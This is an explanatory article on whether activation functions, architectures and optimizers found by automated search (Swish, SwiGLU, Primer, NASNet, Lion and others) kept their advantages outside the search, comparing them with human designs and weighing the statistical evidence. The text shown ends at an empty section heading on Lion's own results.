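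Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, proposed an even earlier close relative of Swish, $\text{GELU}(x) = x\cdot\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below $x$. They started from dropout, a technique that randomly sets some of a network's values to zero during training, and took the average result when larger values are more likely to be kept. For fast computation they suggested $x\cdot\sigma(1.702x)$, which is Swish with $\beta = 1.702$. They also included $x\cdot\sigma(x)$ itself, under the name Sigmoid Linear Unit (SiLU), and found it worse than GELU but usually better than ReLU. The *SiLU* page in the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used software library, credits them with the name.

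The resemblance between these functions has a simple explanation. Rossi (2026), in *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations*, describes a gate that lets the input through once it clears a random threshold $T$. The average output is

$$f(x) = x\cdot P(T \le x)$$

If $T$ is always zero, this is ReLU. If $T$ is normally distributed, it is GELU, and if $T$ follows the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal, it is Swish. $\beta$ only controls how widely the threshold $T$ varies.

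Using scores on a small image network, the search picked from thousands of formulas a function that people had already reached by unrelated theoretical routes, so Swish is unlikely to have won by luck alone. This rediscovery is much weaker evidence that a search can go beyond human ideas. Ramachandran and colleagues had included $\sigma(x_1)\cdot x_2$ among the building blocks, so Swish took only one core unit, with $\beta x$ and $x$ as the inputs. Their paper added the adjustable $\beta$ and, more usefully, tests on large image networks and a Transformer, which SiLU had lacked.

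### From Swish to SwiGLU

Each layer of a Transformer contains a feed-forward block, which processes the vector $x$ for each token separately. In the usual version, a matrix $W_1$ expands the vector, ReLU acts on each entry, and a second matrix $W_2$ shrinks the result again. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the expansion and ReLU with a gated unit:

$$\text{FFN}_{\text{ReLU}}(x) = \max(xW_1,\,0)\,W_2$$

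$$\text{FFN}_{\text{SwiGLU}}(x) = \big(\text{Swish}_1(xW)\otimes xV\big)\,W_2$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so $\text{Swish}_1(xW)$ controls how much of $xV$ gets through. The gating idea came from Dauphin and colleagues, who used it with a plain sigmoid in 2016. Because the gated block has three matrices instead of two, Shazeer cut its inner width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count and computation the same.

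Shazeer's experiment makes it possible to separate the contributions. The models learned to fill gaps in web text for 524,288 steps:

| Feed-forward block | Loss |
|---|---|
| ReLU, no gate | 1.677 |
| Swish, no gate | 1.683 |
| Gate with no activation function | 1.648 |
| Gate with ReLU | 1.645 |
| Gate with Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.636 |
| Gate with GELU (GEGLU) | 1.633 |

Swish on its own didn't help. Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, also measured a slightly higher loss for plain Swish than for ReLU, 1.847 against 1.838, while SwiGLU did well in their tests. In Shazeer's figures, a gate with no activation function provides 0.029 of SwiGLU's 0.041 improvement, or about 70%. Swish can account for at most the rest, and GELU works at least as well in its place. Each full-length figure comes from one run, and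 repeated shorter runs of the same designs varied by 0.003 to 0.010. The results therefore don't show whether SwiGLU or GEGLU is better, and even their lead over a ReLU gate is uncertain.

The machine-found part of SwiGLU is therefore the curve inside the gate. People supplied the gate and the idea of combining the two. They also fixed $\beta$ at 1, which makes Swish identical to the earlier SiLU. This means nothing in SwiGLU was found only by a machine, although Shazeer took the function from the search paper. Theory did not guide the combination either. Shazeer offered no explanation for its success and credited "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the success of gated units as poorly understood.

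SwiGLU still became widely used, though not universal. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) lists it for Meta's Llama 3.2 and lists Swish for Alibaba's Qwen 3, while Google's Gemma 3 uses an approximate GELU. According to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), the Qwen3 technical report specifies SwiGLU for the dense models. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 architecture, the starting point for *Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026), uses squared ReLU.

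Large-scale use has also exposed a weakness that the early tests could not have shown. In *PowLU*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) call SwiGLU a prevalent choice in recent language models, but report sudden jumps in the loss when they trained large models at Ant Group with 8-bit numbers. The jumps appeared mainly after 76,200 steps, while a SwiGLU run with 16-bit numbers stayed stable. For large positive inputs, Swish is nearly the identity, so SwiGLU multiplies two quantities that both grow with the input. Doubling the input then roughly quadruples the output, and 8-bit numbers have too little range for the most extreme outputs.

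PowLU, the proposed replacement for SwiGLU, grows more slowly. In models with 26 to 368 million active parameters, its loss was almost indistinguishable from SwiGLU's, so a comparison at that scale would have given no reason to prefer either. SwiGLU's quadratic growth comes from the multiplication that people added to Swish, which on its own grows no faster than ReLU.

### The 2026 AlphaEvolve search

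In *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to search without a fixed list of building blocks. The search started from ReLU and could propose any Python function that takes an array of numbers and returns one of the same size, within a limit on computation.

The searches tested each candidate on a tiny proxy task, training a network with three internal layers of 64 units for only 50 steps on a synthetic mathematical function. The functions included random polynomials, equations from Feynman's physics lectures, products of sine waves, and spherical harmonics, which are the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. Each search used just one of these datasets.

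Unusually, the search scored functions by how well they helped a network extrapolate beyond its training inputs. A network might train on inputs between 0 and 0.5, and the search then measured its error on inputs between 0.5 and 1. In another version, the network trained on inputs from 0 to 1 and was tested on inputs from −1 to 0. The team hoped that functions which help a network extrapolate on toy problems would also help it generalise on real ones.

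In a typical run, the search first rediscovered Swish. This is less informative than the 2017 rediscovery, because the language model proposing the functions had presumably been trained on the literature. The search then found new combinations of standard pieces, which gave the best balance between score and transfer. Later functions also used the batch, the group of examples that a network processes together. Scores kept improving, but the functions grew more elaborate and fitted the toy datasets more and more closely, which is the meta-overfitting pattern described in the previous section.

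The team studied four new functions closely. Two of them are small modifications of GELU:

$$\text{GELUSine}(x) = \text{GELU}(x) + 0.1\sin x$$

$$\text{GELU-Sinc-Perturbation}(x) = \text{GELU}(x)\left(1+\frac{\sin(\pi x)}{2\pi x}\right)$$

Another, Turbulent, reads the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of all the values that enter the activation function for the whole batch:

$$\text{Turbulent}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\ln\!\left(1+\tfrac{|x|}{2}\right) + 0.2\,e^{-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2s^2}}\sin(2x)$$

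The fourth function, the Gaussian-Modulated Tangent Unit, ranked second to Turbulent in the search setting. To test transfer, the team trained standard networks from scratch on four real tasks. In CLRS-30, networks learn to imitate classical algorithms such as sorting. The team trained them on inputs of length up to 16 and tested them on inputs of length 64. In ogbg-molhiv, networks predict which molecules inhibit HIV, and the test set contains unfamiliar molecular structures. The other two tasks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, have no deliberate shift between training and test data.

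| Function | Search test loss (thousandths) | CLRS-30 | Molecules | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 93.1 | 0.862 | 0.756 | 0.947 | 0.735 |
| GELU | 78.8 | 0.874 | 0.758 | 0.948 | 0.745 |
| GELU-Sinc-Perturbation | 68.7 | 0.887 | 0.776 | 0.948 | 0.739 |
| GELUSine | 54.7 | 0.867 | 0.765 | 0.946 | 0.745 |
| Turbulent | 29.8 | 0.833 | 0.755 | 0.886 | 0.610 |

Turbulent scored highest in the search, where it cut ReLU's error by two thirds, but it did worse than ReLU on all four real tasks, including by 12.5 percentage points on ImageNet. Of the four new functions, GELU-Sinc-Perturbation had the smallest lead in the search but did best overall outside it.

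### Why did functions that read the batch fail on images?

Vitvitskyi and colleagues attribute the worst results on images to functions that use statistics of the whole batch. These functions probably worked in the search because every test input came from outside the training range. The mean and spread of a test batch could therefore show that the inputs had shifted, and a function could use them to adjust its output for the whole batch. An ordinary image test has no such shift to detect. An average over all the images, positions and features in a batch holds little information about any one image, but it still changes with whichever images share the batch, so using it probably adds noise.

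This can't explain all the failures, because the published code of the others is different. Symmetric Phase-Flipped, for example, had an error of at most 0.004 on all four synthetic datasets, where GELU's error reached 0.195, but it scored 0.229 on CIFAR-10 and close to zero on ImageNet. Its code uses neighbouring features of the same example and never averages over the batch. Phase-Locked Entropic Repulsion, which ran out of memory on three of the four real tasks, transforms each number separately through ten rounds of a chaotic simulation.

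Even Turbulent has another possible defect, because the slope of its logarithmic part falls from one half toward zero for large inputs, which could weaken the gradient in a deep network. The team doesn't report rerunning it with $\mu$ and $s$ fixed, which would show how much of the damage comes from the batch.

GELU-Sinc-Perturbation is the more interesting result, though the evidence for it is still slight. It beats ReLU by 2.5 percentage points on CLRS-30, but GELU, which people designed in 2016, already beats ReLU by 1.2 points there, and on ImageNet GELU is ahead by 0.6. The team reports one figure per task, with no estimate of noise. It also chose this function after seeing how nine candidates did on the same four tasks, so some of the lead may be selection bias. Repeated runs and new tasks would settle that, as would tests on a language model, which the team did not include and where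 plain Swish had already failed to beat ReLU.

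## Did architectures found by search transfer better than those designed by people?

An architecture search can change more of a network than a search for activation functions can, including every layer and the connections between layers. Several designs found this way kept working on larger datasets and in other codebases. For image networks, though, most of the improvement came from the search spaces and training methods that people built, since random designs from the same spaces, trained the same way, did nearly as well. Searches for better Transformers had more room to find something new. One of them produced Primer, whose simplest part, squared ReLU, is now used in some large language models. Two controlled studies have compared Transformer changes from many sources under one training recipe, but only three of those changes came from searches, which is too few to show whether people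 or searches produce more general designs.

### NASNet's move from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) wanted an architecture for ImageNet, but searching on it directly would have taken a great deal of compute. They searched on CIFAR-10 instead and planned the search space so that the result could transfer. The search designed only cells, small groups of operations that the finished network repeats many times. People fixed the rest, including how the cells stack, where the network shrinks the image and how much it widens at each of those points. For ImageNet, the team stacked more copies of the same cells and trained the new network from scratch.

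A controller network built each cell from five blocks. For each block, it picked two earlier outputs, applied one of 13 operations to each, and added or joined the results. Zoph and colleagues chose the 13 operations because they were common in networks designed by people. The search ran for four days on 500 GPUs.

The largest network, NASNet-A, reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet, 1.2 percentage points above the best published human design, with 28% less computation. A small version reached 74.0%, compared with 70.9% for the best human-designed network for phones. NASNet features also improved object detection. The cells therefore transferred to a harder dataset, several network sizes and another task.

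It is less clear how much of the lead came from the cells. The team also introduced a new training technique, ScheduledDropPath, which randomly switches off paths inside a cell, increasingly often as training goes on. It improved NASNet considerably, and the published human designs had not used it. On CIFAR-10, which network did better depended on the training method. With standard training, a human-designed network had 2.86% error and a NASNet of similar size had 2.97%. When both used cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image, the human-designed network had 2.56% error and NASNet had 2.40%. Zoph and colleagues also tried picking cells at random and keeping the best, which was only slightly worse than using the controller. They concluded that their search space was well constructed and that random search is hard to beat.

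### Random designs as a baseline

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, measured how much the searching itself contributes. They took eight methods of neural architecture search (NAS) and five image datasets. For each combination, they trained eight networks that the method had found and eight random ones from the same search space, all with the same training. They then compared the average accuracies:

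$$\text{RI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{search}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{random}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{random}}}$$

The random designs were better in 13 of the 40 combinations. The search methods improved on them by more than 1% in only seven, and only one method, PDARTS, beat random designs on all five datasets. On CIFAR-10, where the methods' inventors had tuned their settings, the largest improvement was 0.74%.

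One reason is that the networks available to the search differed little in accuracy. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random networks from the search space of DARTS, a widely used search method. The networks' accuracies on CIFAR-10 ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with an average of 97.03%, so any procedure that picks a network from this space will get a good result. Switching to a deliberately cruder set of operations lowered the average by only 0.18 percentage points.

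Changes to the training recipe mattered much more. Longer training, wider layers, AutoAugment and a few other techniques together raised the accuracy of random DARTS networks by over 3 points. The best of eight random networks then reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the record at the time. So a team that introduces a search method and a better training recipe together can set a record that a random design with the same recipe would nearly have matched.

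Yang and colleagues also tested how stable the rankings were by training 32 random designs twice with different seeds. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.48, which means that about 74% of pairs of designs kept their order. Accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average. If the noise is normal, its standard deviation is about 0.12 points per run. Removing this noise from the spread of 0.23 points among the 214 designs leaves true differences with a standard deviation of about 0.20 points.

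DARTS searches with 8 cells and then builds the final network with 20, so Yang and colleagues also compared how designs ranked at those two depths. The correlation between the rankings was 0.54, and some designs moved by as many as 18 places out of 32. They took this as evidence that the shallow network is a misleading proxy for the deeper one. But retraining at the same depth changed the rankings just as much, so noise could explain most of the effect.

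Random search, which draws many designs and keeps the best, is a stronger baseline than an average random design. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, combined it with early stopping, which abandons weak candidates partway through training. The combination reached 2.85% error on CIFAR-10, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method. It also roughly matched ENAS on a small language benchmark. DARTS, another search method, still did better. They also checked 12 conference papers that had introduced new search methods and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

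NASNet was not among the eight methods that Yang and colleagues tested, and its success on ImageNet still holds, but these checks change the likely explanation for it. The search built cells from operations that people already trusted, and the cells were arranged in a layout that people had designed, so any cell the search picked would probably have transferred fairly well.

### Primer

*Primer* (So et al., 2021) gave its search far more freedom. The candidates were programs made of basic operations such as adding, squaring and multiplying matrices, and even attention had to be assembled from these. Of random programs as long as a Transformer, 78% broke down within five minutes of training, so the team filled the starting population with copies of the Transformer and let evolution modify them.

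The proxy was a language model of about 35 million parameters that read passages of 64 tokens. Its score was perplexity, the exponential of the loss, after a fixed amount of training time, so a design that slowed down each step could win only if it learned enough extra per step to compensate. The search was meant to find designs that did well after 24 hours of training on a TPU, but it gave each candidate at most seven hours. It dropped the weaker half at each of four checkpoints, which brought the average down to 1.1 hours. After about 25,000 candidates, So and colleagues retrained the top 100 for the full 24 hours and took the best. Retraining also removed some of the selection bias.

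Two changes account for most of the improvement. The feed-forward block uses squared ReLU, $\max(x,0)^2$, in place of ReLU. The other change is in attention, which computes three vectors for each token, a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with other tokens' keys to decide how much of each value to use. Primer first mixes each of these vectors with those of the two preceding tokens. For entry $c$ of the vector at position $t$,

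$$x'_{t,c} = w_{0,c}\,x_{t,c} + w_{1,c}\,x_{t-1,c} + w_{2,c}\,x_{t-2,c}$$

where the network learns the weights $w$. This is a depthwise convolution: it combines neighbouring positions but keeps the entries of the vector separate.

Both changes are close to things people had already tried. Depthwise convolutions had appeared in Transformers before, though not in this position as far as So and colleagues knew. Squared ReLU is what a ReLU gate becomes when its two matrices are the same:

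$$\max(xW,0)\otimes xW = \max(xW,0)^2$$

A search scores whole programs, so a useless or harmful change can survive if it is in the same program as a good one. To tell them apart, the Primer team tested each change in two codebases, by adding it alone to a plain Transformer and by removing it from Primer.

| Change in the winning program | Result outside the search |
|---|---|
| Squared ReLU | Helped in both codebases |
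| Depthwise convolution in attention | Helped in both codebases |
| Feed-forward layer 12 times the model's width instead of 4 | Large gain at 35 million parameters, less useful in larger models |
| Learned scaling after the attention weights | Helped on fixed-length text, cannot handle variable lengths |
| Partly shared weights for queries and keys | Usually hurt |
| Altered normalisation | Helped in some cases only |
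| Multiplication by −1.12 | No meaningful effect |

The search clearly fitted the wide feed-forward layer to the proxy's size and the scaling after attention to its fixed-length passages. David So and colleagues recommend Primer-EZ, a version with only the first two changes.

### How large were Primer's savings?

The next table shows speedups over a plain Transformer. Transformer++ is a stronger baseline with SwiGLU and a simpler form of normalisation.

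| Test | Parameters | Transformer++ | Primer | Primer-EZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search task, original code, TPU | 35M | 1.37 | 2.12 | 2.34 |
| Search task, original code, GPU | 35M | 1.54 | 2.13 | 2.03 |
| Search task, T5 code, TPU | 35M | 1.33 | 1.72 | 1.75 |
| Web text (C4), T5 code | 110M | 1.64 | 1.91 | 1.90 |
| Books (PG19), T5 code | 110M | 1.20 | 1.81 | 1.98 |

Primer kept its full speedup when moved from TPU to GPU. Moving it to T5, another Google codebase, reduced the speedup from 2.12x to 1.72x, but the remaining advantage held on larger datasets and with a model three times the size. The team used each codebase's default settings and did not retune them for Primer.

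In the run that produced the best-known figure, with 537 million parameters and T5's published training recipe, Primer reached the original architecture's final quality with 4.2 times less computation. But the original architecture was a weak baseline. It took 15,700 TPU-hours to reach that quality, while Transformer++ took 4,600 and Primer 3,800. Transformer++ was therefore already 3.4 times as fast as the original, and Primer was only 1.2 times as fast as Transformer++. Primer was twice as fast at reaching the better quality that Transformer++ had by the end of its own run, taking 8,300 TPU-hours against 16,500.

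The same two designs can thus differ by a factor of 1.2 or 2.0, depending on the quality level at which they are compared. Late in a run, the loss falls so slowly that even a small lead amounts to many hours of training. As So and colleagues point out, anyone could inflate such a ratio by training the baseline for longer than necessary, which is why they copied a published recipe.

They also report that Primer's gains grow with scale, but this refers to the amount of computation saved. Across models of 23 to 385 million parameters, with the best size chosen for each budget, the loss followed $L = aC^{-k}$, where $C$ is training computation. The exponent $k$ was roughly the same for both architectures, so the speedup at any given loss is

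$$\frac{C_{\text{Transformer}}}{C_{\text{Primer}}} = \left(\frac{a_{\text{Transformer}}}{a_{\text{Primer}}}\right)^{1/k}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $C$, so these fits give no reason to expect the speedup ratio to rise on larger runs. A constant ratio would still save more hours on a larger run.

In the largest test, a 1.9-billion-parameter Primer matched a Transformer with GELU using a third of the computation. Given one example of each of 27 language tasks, it was better on five, worse on one and about equal on the rest. With equal computation, it was better on 15 and worse on two. The computation saved was about nine times what the search had used. But the baseline had no gate in its feed-forward block, so the saving would probably have been smaller in a comparison with Transformer++.

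Primer's advantage nearly disappeared in an encoder-decoder, a model that reads text with one network and writes with another. When So and colleagues trained one to fill gaps in text, using Primer-EZ in the decoder, its loss was 1.787, compared with 1.792 for Transformer++. They trained each model once.

### The Evolved Transformer among human designs

So and colleagues ran all these tests on their own discovery, Primer. The 2021 study by Narang, Fedus and colleagues predates Primer, but it tested more than 40 changes from many sources in T5's code, all with a 223-million-parameter encoder-decoder and the same training settings. Most of the changes did not help. Those that did were mostly small, such as a new activation function, or made the model larger or slower, or came from the same codebase.

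Coding errors probably don't explain the failures. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 changes to review their implementations, and all six who replied confirmed them. Poor tuning is harder to rule out. The team tried 25 configurations of one human design, the Universal Transformer, and reduced its early loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still higher than the plain Transformer's 2.182. They did not do this for the other designs.

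One of the architectures was machine-found. The Evolved Transformer came from a 2019 evolutionary search that started, like Primer's, from the Transformer.

| Measure | Evolved Transformer | Plain Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 217M | 223M |
| Training steps per second | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Final loss | 1.863 | 1.838 |
| Language understanding (SuperGLUE) | 73.67 | 71.66 |
| Summarisation (XSum) | 10.76 | 17.78 |
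| Question answering (WebQuestions) | 24.07 | 23.02 |
| English-German translation (BLEU) | 26.58 | 26.62 |

It trained more slowly, ended with a higher loss and did much worse at summarisation, but did better on two other tasks. Its loss was the eighth lowest of the 17 alternative architectures. People designed all five that beat the plain Transformer on loss, but three of those had about two to five times as many parameters.

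So and colleagues later found a likely reason for the disappointing result. The Evolved Transformer's search had compared candidates after a fixed number of training steps. The design did transfer by that measure, with a perplexity of 19.37 after a million steps on C4, against 19.82 for a plain Transformer. But it has more layers and runs more slowly, so it completed only 668,000 steps in the time the plain Transformer took for a million, and with equal time it was no better. Primer's search avoided this problem by scoring candidates on training time.

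### A noise floor for small gains

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) updated the 2021 comparison with newer changes and larger models. They tested 19 changes against a baseline that used SwiGLU. They trained each 1.2-billion-parameter model on 23 billion tokens with the same recipe, then evaluated it on 12 downstream tests of skills such as answering questions. Only one change, squared ReLU, came from an automated search, and the team widened the feed-forward layer in that model to keep the parameter count equal.

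To find the noise floor, Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline with three seeds. Its average scores were 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, with a mean of 48.29% and a standard deviation of 0.21 points. They expressed every other result as a distance from this mean:

$$z = \frac{\text{score} - 48.29}{0.21}$$

Six changes scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below, and seven fell in between. Squared ReLU reached 48.78%, or $z = +2.36$ before rounding. If the change did nothing, a difference that large would arise by chance about 1.8% of the time. But with 19 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 62%. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by multiplying each probability by the number of tests, which gives 0.35 for squared ReLU, far above the 0.05 threshold.

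Two improvements survived the correction, both designed by people. Softpick sets below-average attention weights to exactly zero, and HybridNorm changes where the network normalises its values. When the team trained HybridNorm at 3 billion parameters, training broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 with all three seeds. A different training recipe might have prevented this, but there was no sign in the smaller model that one was needed.

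Even the corrected results look more certain than they are, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. A t-test that allows for this gives squared ReLU a p-value of about 0.18 before any correction. Softpick also had three runs of its own, and Zhao and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0053 for the direct comparison, which rises to 0.10 when multiplied by 19 as a correction. The study is therefore better at identifying the large failures than at confirming gains of half a point.

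At 3 billion parameters, all seven promising changes that completed training beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points, but their ranking changed. Softpick dropped from first to sixth, and squared ReLU came seventh, with a lead of 0.9 points. This is encouraging for the group, but all seven leads depend on a single baseline run, and a low score on that run by chance would have made every change look good.

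### When loss and downstream scores disagree

Zhao and colleagues judged designs by downstream scores because loss can hide serious damage. They give both figures for six models:

| Design | Validation loss | Average downstream score |
|---|---|---|
| QK-Norm | 2.477 | 48.8% |
| Softpick | 2.481 | 49.2% |
| Baseline | 2.489 | 48.3% |
| Sigmoid attention | 2.547 | 32.2% |
| SSMax | 2.563 | 42.1% |
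| AttnRes | 2.817 | 42.2% |

Sigmoid attention and SSMax, which change how attention weights are computed, ended within 3% of the baseline's loss but scored 16 and 6 points lower, respectively. AttnRes scored almost the same as SSMax despite a much higher loss.

The largest drop for sigmoid attention was on LAMBADA, where accuracy fell from 42% to near zero. In this task the model must guess the last word of a passage, which often requires finding one particular earlier word. Ordinary attention can put almost all its weight on that word. In Zhao and colleagues' version of sigmoid attention, each weight is a number between 0 and 1 divided by the length of the text, so with 1,024 tokens no word can receive more than about a thousandth. The rest of the network could compensate by scaling up its values, but the drop may be due more to this implementation than to sigmoid attention in general.

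The exact size of the gap is also doubtful. According to the same paper, sigmoid attention lost 3 to 8 points on each of the other 11 tests. Including LAMBADA, the average drop would be at most 11 points, not 16. The losses described for SSMax on individual tasks are also too small to average 6 points.

A 3% difference in loss is not small. Loshchilov and Ginsburg estimate that a 1% improvement is equivalent to 20 to 25% of the training in their models. In the table, ranking by loss correctly placed both winners above the baseline and all three failures below it, but the differences in loss did not accurately reflect how bad the failures were.

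Narang and colleagues had found a similar pattern across their variants, with rank correlations between loss and task scores ranging from 0.69 for question answering to 0.87 for language understanding. The Evolved Transformer was one of the exceptions. It scored 10.76 on summarisation, while another variant with almost the same loss scored 17.58. A search that scores candidates only by loss would probably get the broad ranking right but could choose a design that does poorly on a specific task.

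### Where squared ReLU went next

Squared ReLU has since been used in models much larger than the 35-million-parameter ones in the search. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 architecture uses it, as do the 7-billion-parameter model in *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity* (2025) and the small language model in *iFairy* (2025), whose weights can take only four values. Zhao and colleagues also list Google's PaLM among the models that use it, but according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), PaLM uses SwiGLU.

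Some models use squared ReLU for reasons other than better accuracy. In the 7-billion-parameter model, replacing SwiGLU with squared ReLU left accuracy about the same but made 84 to 98% of the feed-forward activations zero. A GPU can skip many of the multiplications by zero, which made the feed-forward blocks up to 1.3 times as fast. Primer's search scored training efficiency on dense hardware operations, so this benefit did not affect its choice of squared ReLU. *iFairy* gives a different reason, that squared ReLU keeps the zeros of ReLU but removes the abrupt change of slope at zero.

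So and colleagues found squared ReLU better than SwiGLU in a 110-million-parameter model. Loshchilov and Ginsburg found SwiGLU better in models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. Its validation loss was lower at all six sizes they tested, by 0.38% at the smallest and 0.82% at the largest. SwiGLU ran up to 5% slower, but they estimate that it still saves 15 to 20% of training overall. Their models keep weight and activation vectors at a fixed length, which ordinary Transformers don't, so model size may not explain the different result. Zhao and colleagues found squared ReLU slightly better in an ordinary Transformer with 1.2 billion parameters.

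Squaring also makes large values larger. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) traces unusually large activations in the early layers of a small GPT model and finds that squaring amplifies them. Capping the output at 50 removed these spikes without hurting quality, but a cap of 15 made the model worse.

### Can these results separate human from machine designs?

The two controlled studies included three machine-found changes. Swish and the Evolved Transformer both ended with a higher loss than the plain Transformer, and squared ReLU scored above its baseline by a margin that could be due to chance. If squared ReLU counts as a success, one in three changes succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. By the same loose standard, 5 of the 18 human designs in the 2026 study succeeded. Neither study included Primer's convolution, which gave a 1.76x speedup on the search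 task without squared ReLU.

The samples are also not random, because researchers publish the designs that worked for them, whether found by search or designed by hand, and both teams chose from those published designs. Some human designs also had to run in simplified form. HyperConnections, which replaces the single path between layers with several, did badly in the 2026 study, but the shared code could support only part of the original method.

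It is also hard to separate the effect of a change's origin from the effect of its size. Squared ReLU is a tiny edit to a human design, while the Evolved Transformer rearranged whole layers. Narang and colleagues found that people's small changes also transferred more often than their large ones. Size doesn't explain everything, since Swish was a one-line change and didn't help.

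## Did the Lion optimizer hold up outside its search?

Lion held up only partly outside its search. It worked on tasks more than 10,000 times larger than those used to score it during the search. It improved several image models and needs less memory than AdamW. In language models, however, independent researchers who tuned both optimizers mostly found Lion about as good as AdamW or slightly worse. Optimizers designed by people also lost much of their reported advantage under careful tuning, so Lion's weaker results are probably not due to its discovery by machine.

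### How the search dealt with meta-overfitting

The search scored its mutated programs on 20-minute proxy tasks. The image proxy trained a three-layer Transformer on a tenth of ImageNet, with the images shrunk to 64×64 pixels. The language proxy trained a two-layer Transformer on passages of 32 tokens with a vocabulary of 3,000. The largest target tasks took days on 512 newer chips.

Chen and colleagues ran the search five times, then ran a further round starting from the best program so far. In total, this took the equivalent of about 3,000 days on a single TPU v2 chip. They also ran a search that could change only AdamW's numerical constants. It scored clearly worse despite using four times as much computation, so the gain on the proxy came from new formulas as well as better settings.

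Throughout each search, the team also tested programs on a check task about 500 times larger than the proxy. In one search, results on the check task peaked about 15% of the way through and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising. In another, the decline began at about 90%. This is the meta-overfitting described earlier, and the proxy score alone did not reveal it. Half of the 50 searches began to meta-overfit early, but some did so much later, and the later ones tended to produce better programs. This is partly expected, since a search that keeps improving on the check task for longer has more time to reach a good result, but it is still a reason to repeat a search several times and compare the results on a larger task.

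Promising programs then went through a staged selection that Chen and colleagues call a funnel. In their example, a program first had to beat the baseline on a task 10 times the size of the proxy, and those that did were tested on one 100 times the size. This removes programs that fail on tasks moderately larger than the proxy, using a small fraction of the compute of a full test. The largest target tasks are still at least 100 times larger than the last one in the funnel.

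### From the raw program to Lion

Of AdamW's two running averages, $m$ (of the gradient, called the momentum) and $v$ (of the squared gradient), Lion keeps only $m$. With gradient $g_t$ and weight $\theta$, AdamW's rule at step $t$ is

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} + \lambda\theta_{t-1}\right)$$

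Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and the hats mark a correction that matters only early in training. The term with $\lambda$ is weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero. Lion's rule is

$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\left(\text{sign}(c_t) + \lambda\theta_{t-1}\right)$$

$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t$$

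The sign is +1 or −1, so every weight moves by exactly $\eta$, apart from weight decay. Suppose two weights have both had a steady gradient of 0.1, so that $m = 0.1$ and $v = 0.01$ for each. Now one receives a gradient of 2 and the other a gradient of 0.01. With the default settings, and ignoring weight decay, the next step is:

| | Large gradient | Small gradient |
|---|---|---|
| New gradient | 2 | 0.01 |
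| Lion's mixture $c_t$ | 0.29 | 0.091 |
| Lion's step | $\eta$ | $\eta$ |
| AdamW's step | $2.45\,\eta$ | $0.91\,\eta$ |

AdamW also evens out differences in gradient scale over the long run. Weights with constant gradients of 10 and 0.001 both end up moving by about $\eta$ per step. The two optimizers differ more when gradients are noisy. If a weight's gradient flips at random between +1 and −1, the flips mostly cancel out in AdamW's running average, and its typical step is about $0.23\,\eta$. Lion still takes a full step of $\eta$, in a direction set mostly by chance. Lion therefore needs a smaller learning rate, and it should benefit more from large batches, which reduce the noise by averaging the gradient over more examples.

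The search produced a 21-line program that looked nothing like these three lines. Many of its lines had no effect on the result, and removing them left 12. The team then cut the program to six lines. They dropped a line that limited the size of the gradient and another that took its arcsine, because results were no worse without them. Three other lines computed a number's sign in a roundabout way, by squaring the number, taking the square root and dividing the original number by the result.

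The last simplification merged two running averages into one. In the raw program, one average used the constant 0.9 and the next used 1.109. Substituting the first into the second gives

$$v \leftarrow -0.109\,g + 1.109\,(0.1\,g + 0.9\,v) \approx 0.002\,g + 0.998\,v$$

Chen and colleagues rounded the constants to 0.9 and 1.1 and used their product, 0.99, as Lion's default $\beta_2$. A running average with factor $\beta$ covers roughly the last $1/(1-\beta)$ steps. That is about 560 steps for the raw program but 100 for Lion, so the default is partly a human choice.

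People had already built optimizers that use the sign of the momentum. The search that produced Lion added the use of different factors for the step and the stored average. To test this change, the team trained Vision Transformers with a single factor of either 0.9 or 0.99. ImageNet accuracy was 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points lower than with Lion, and also lower than with AdamW. The search therefore contributed something new that measurably helped, unlike the search that produced Swish, a formula people already knew.

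### Chen and colleagues' own results

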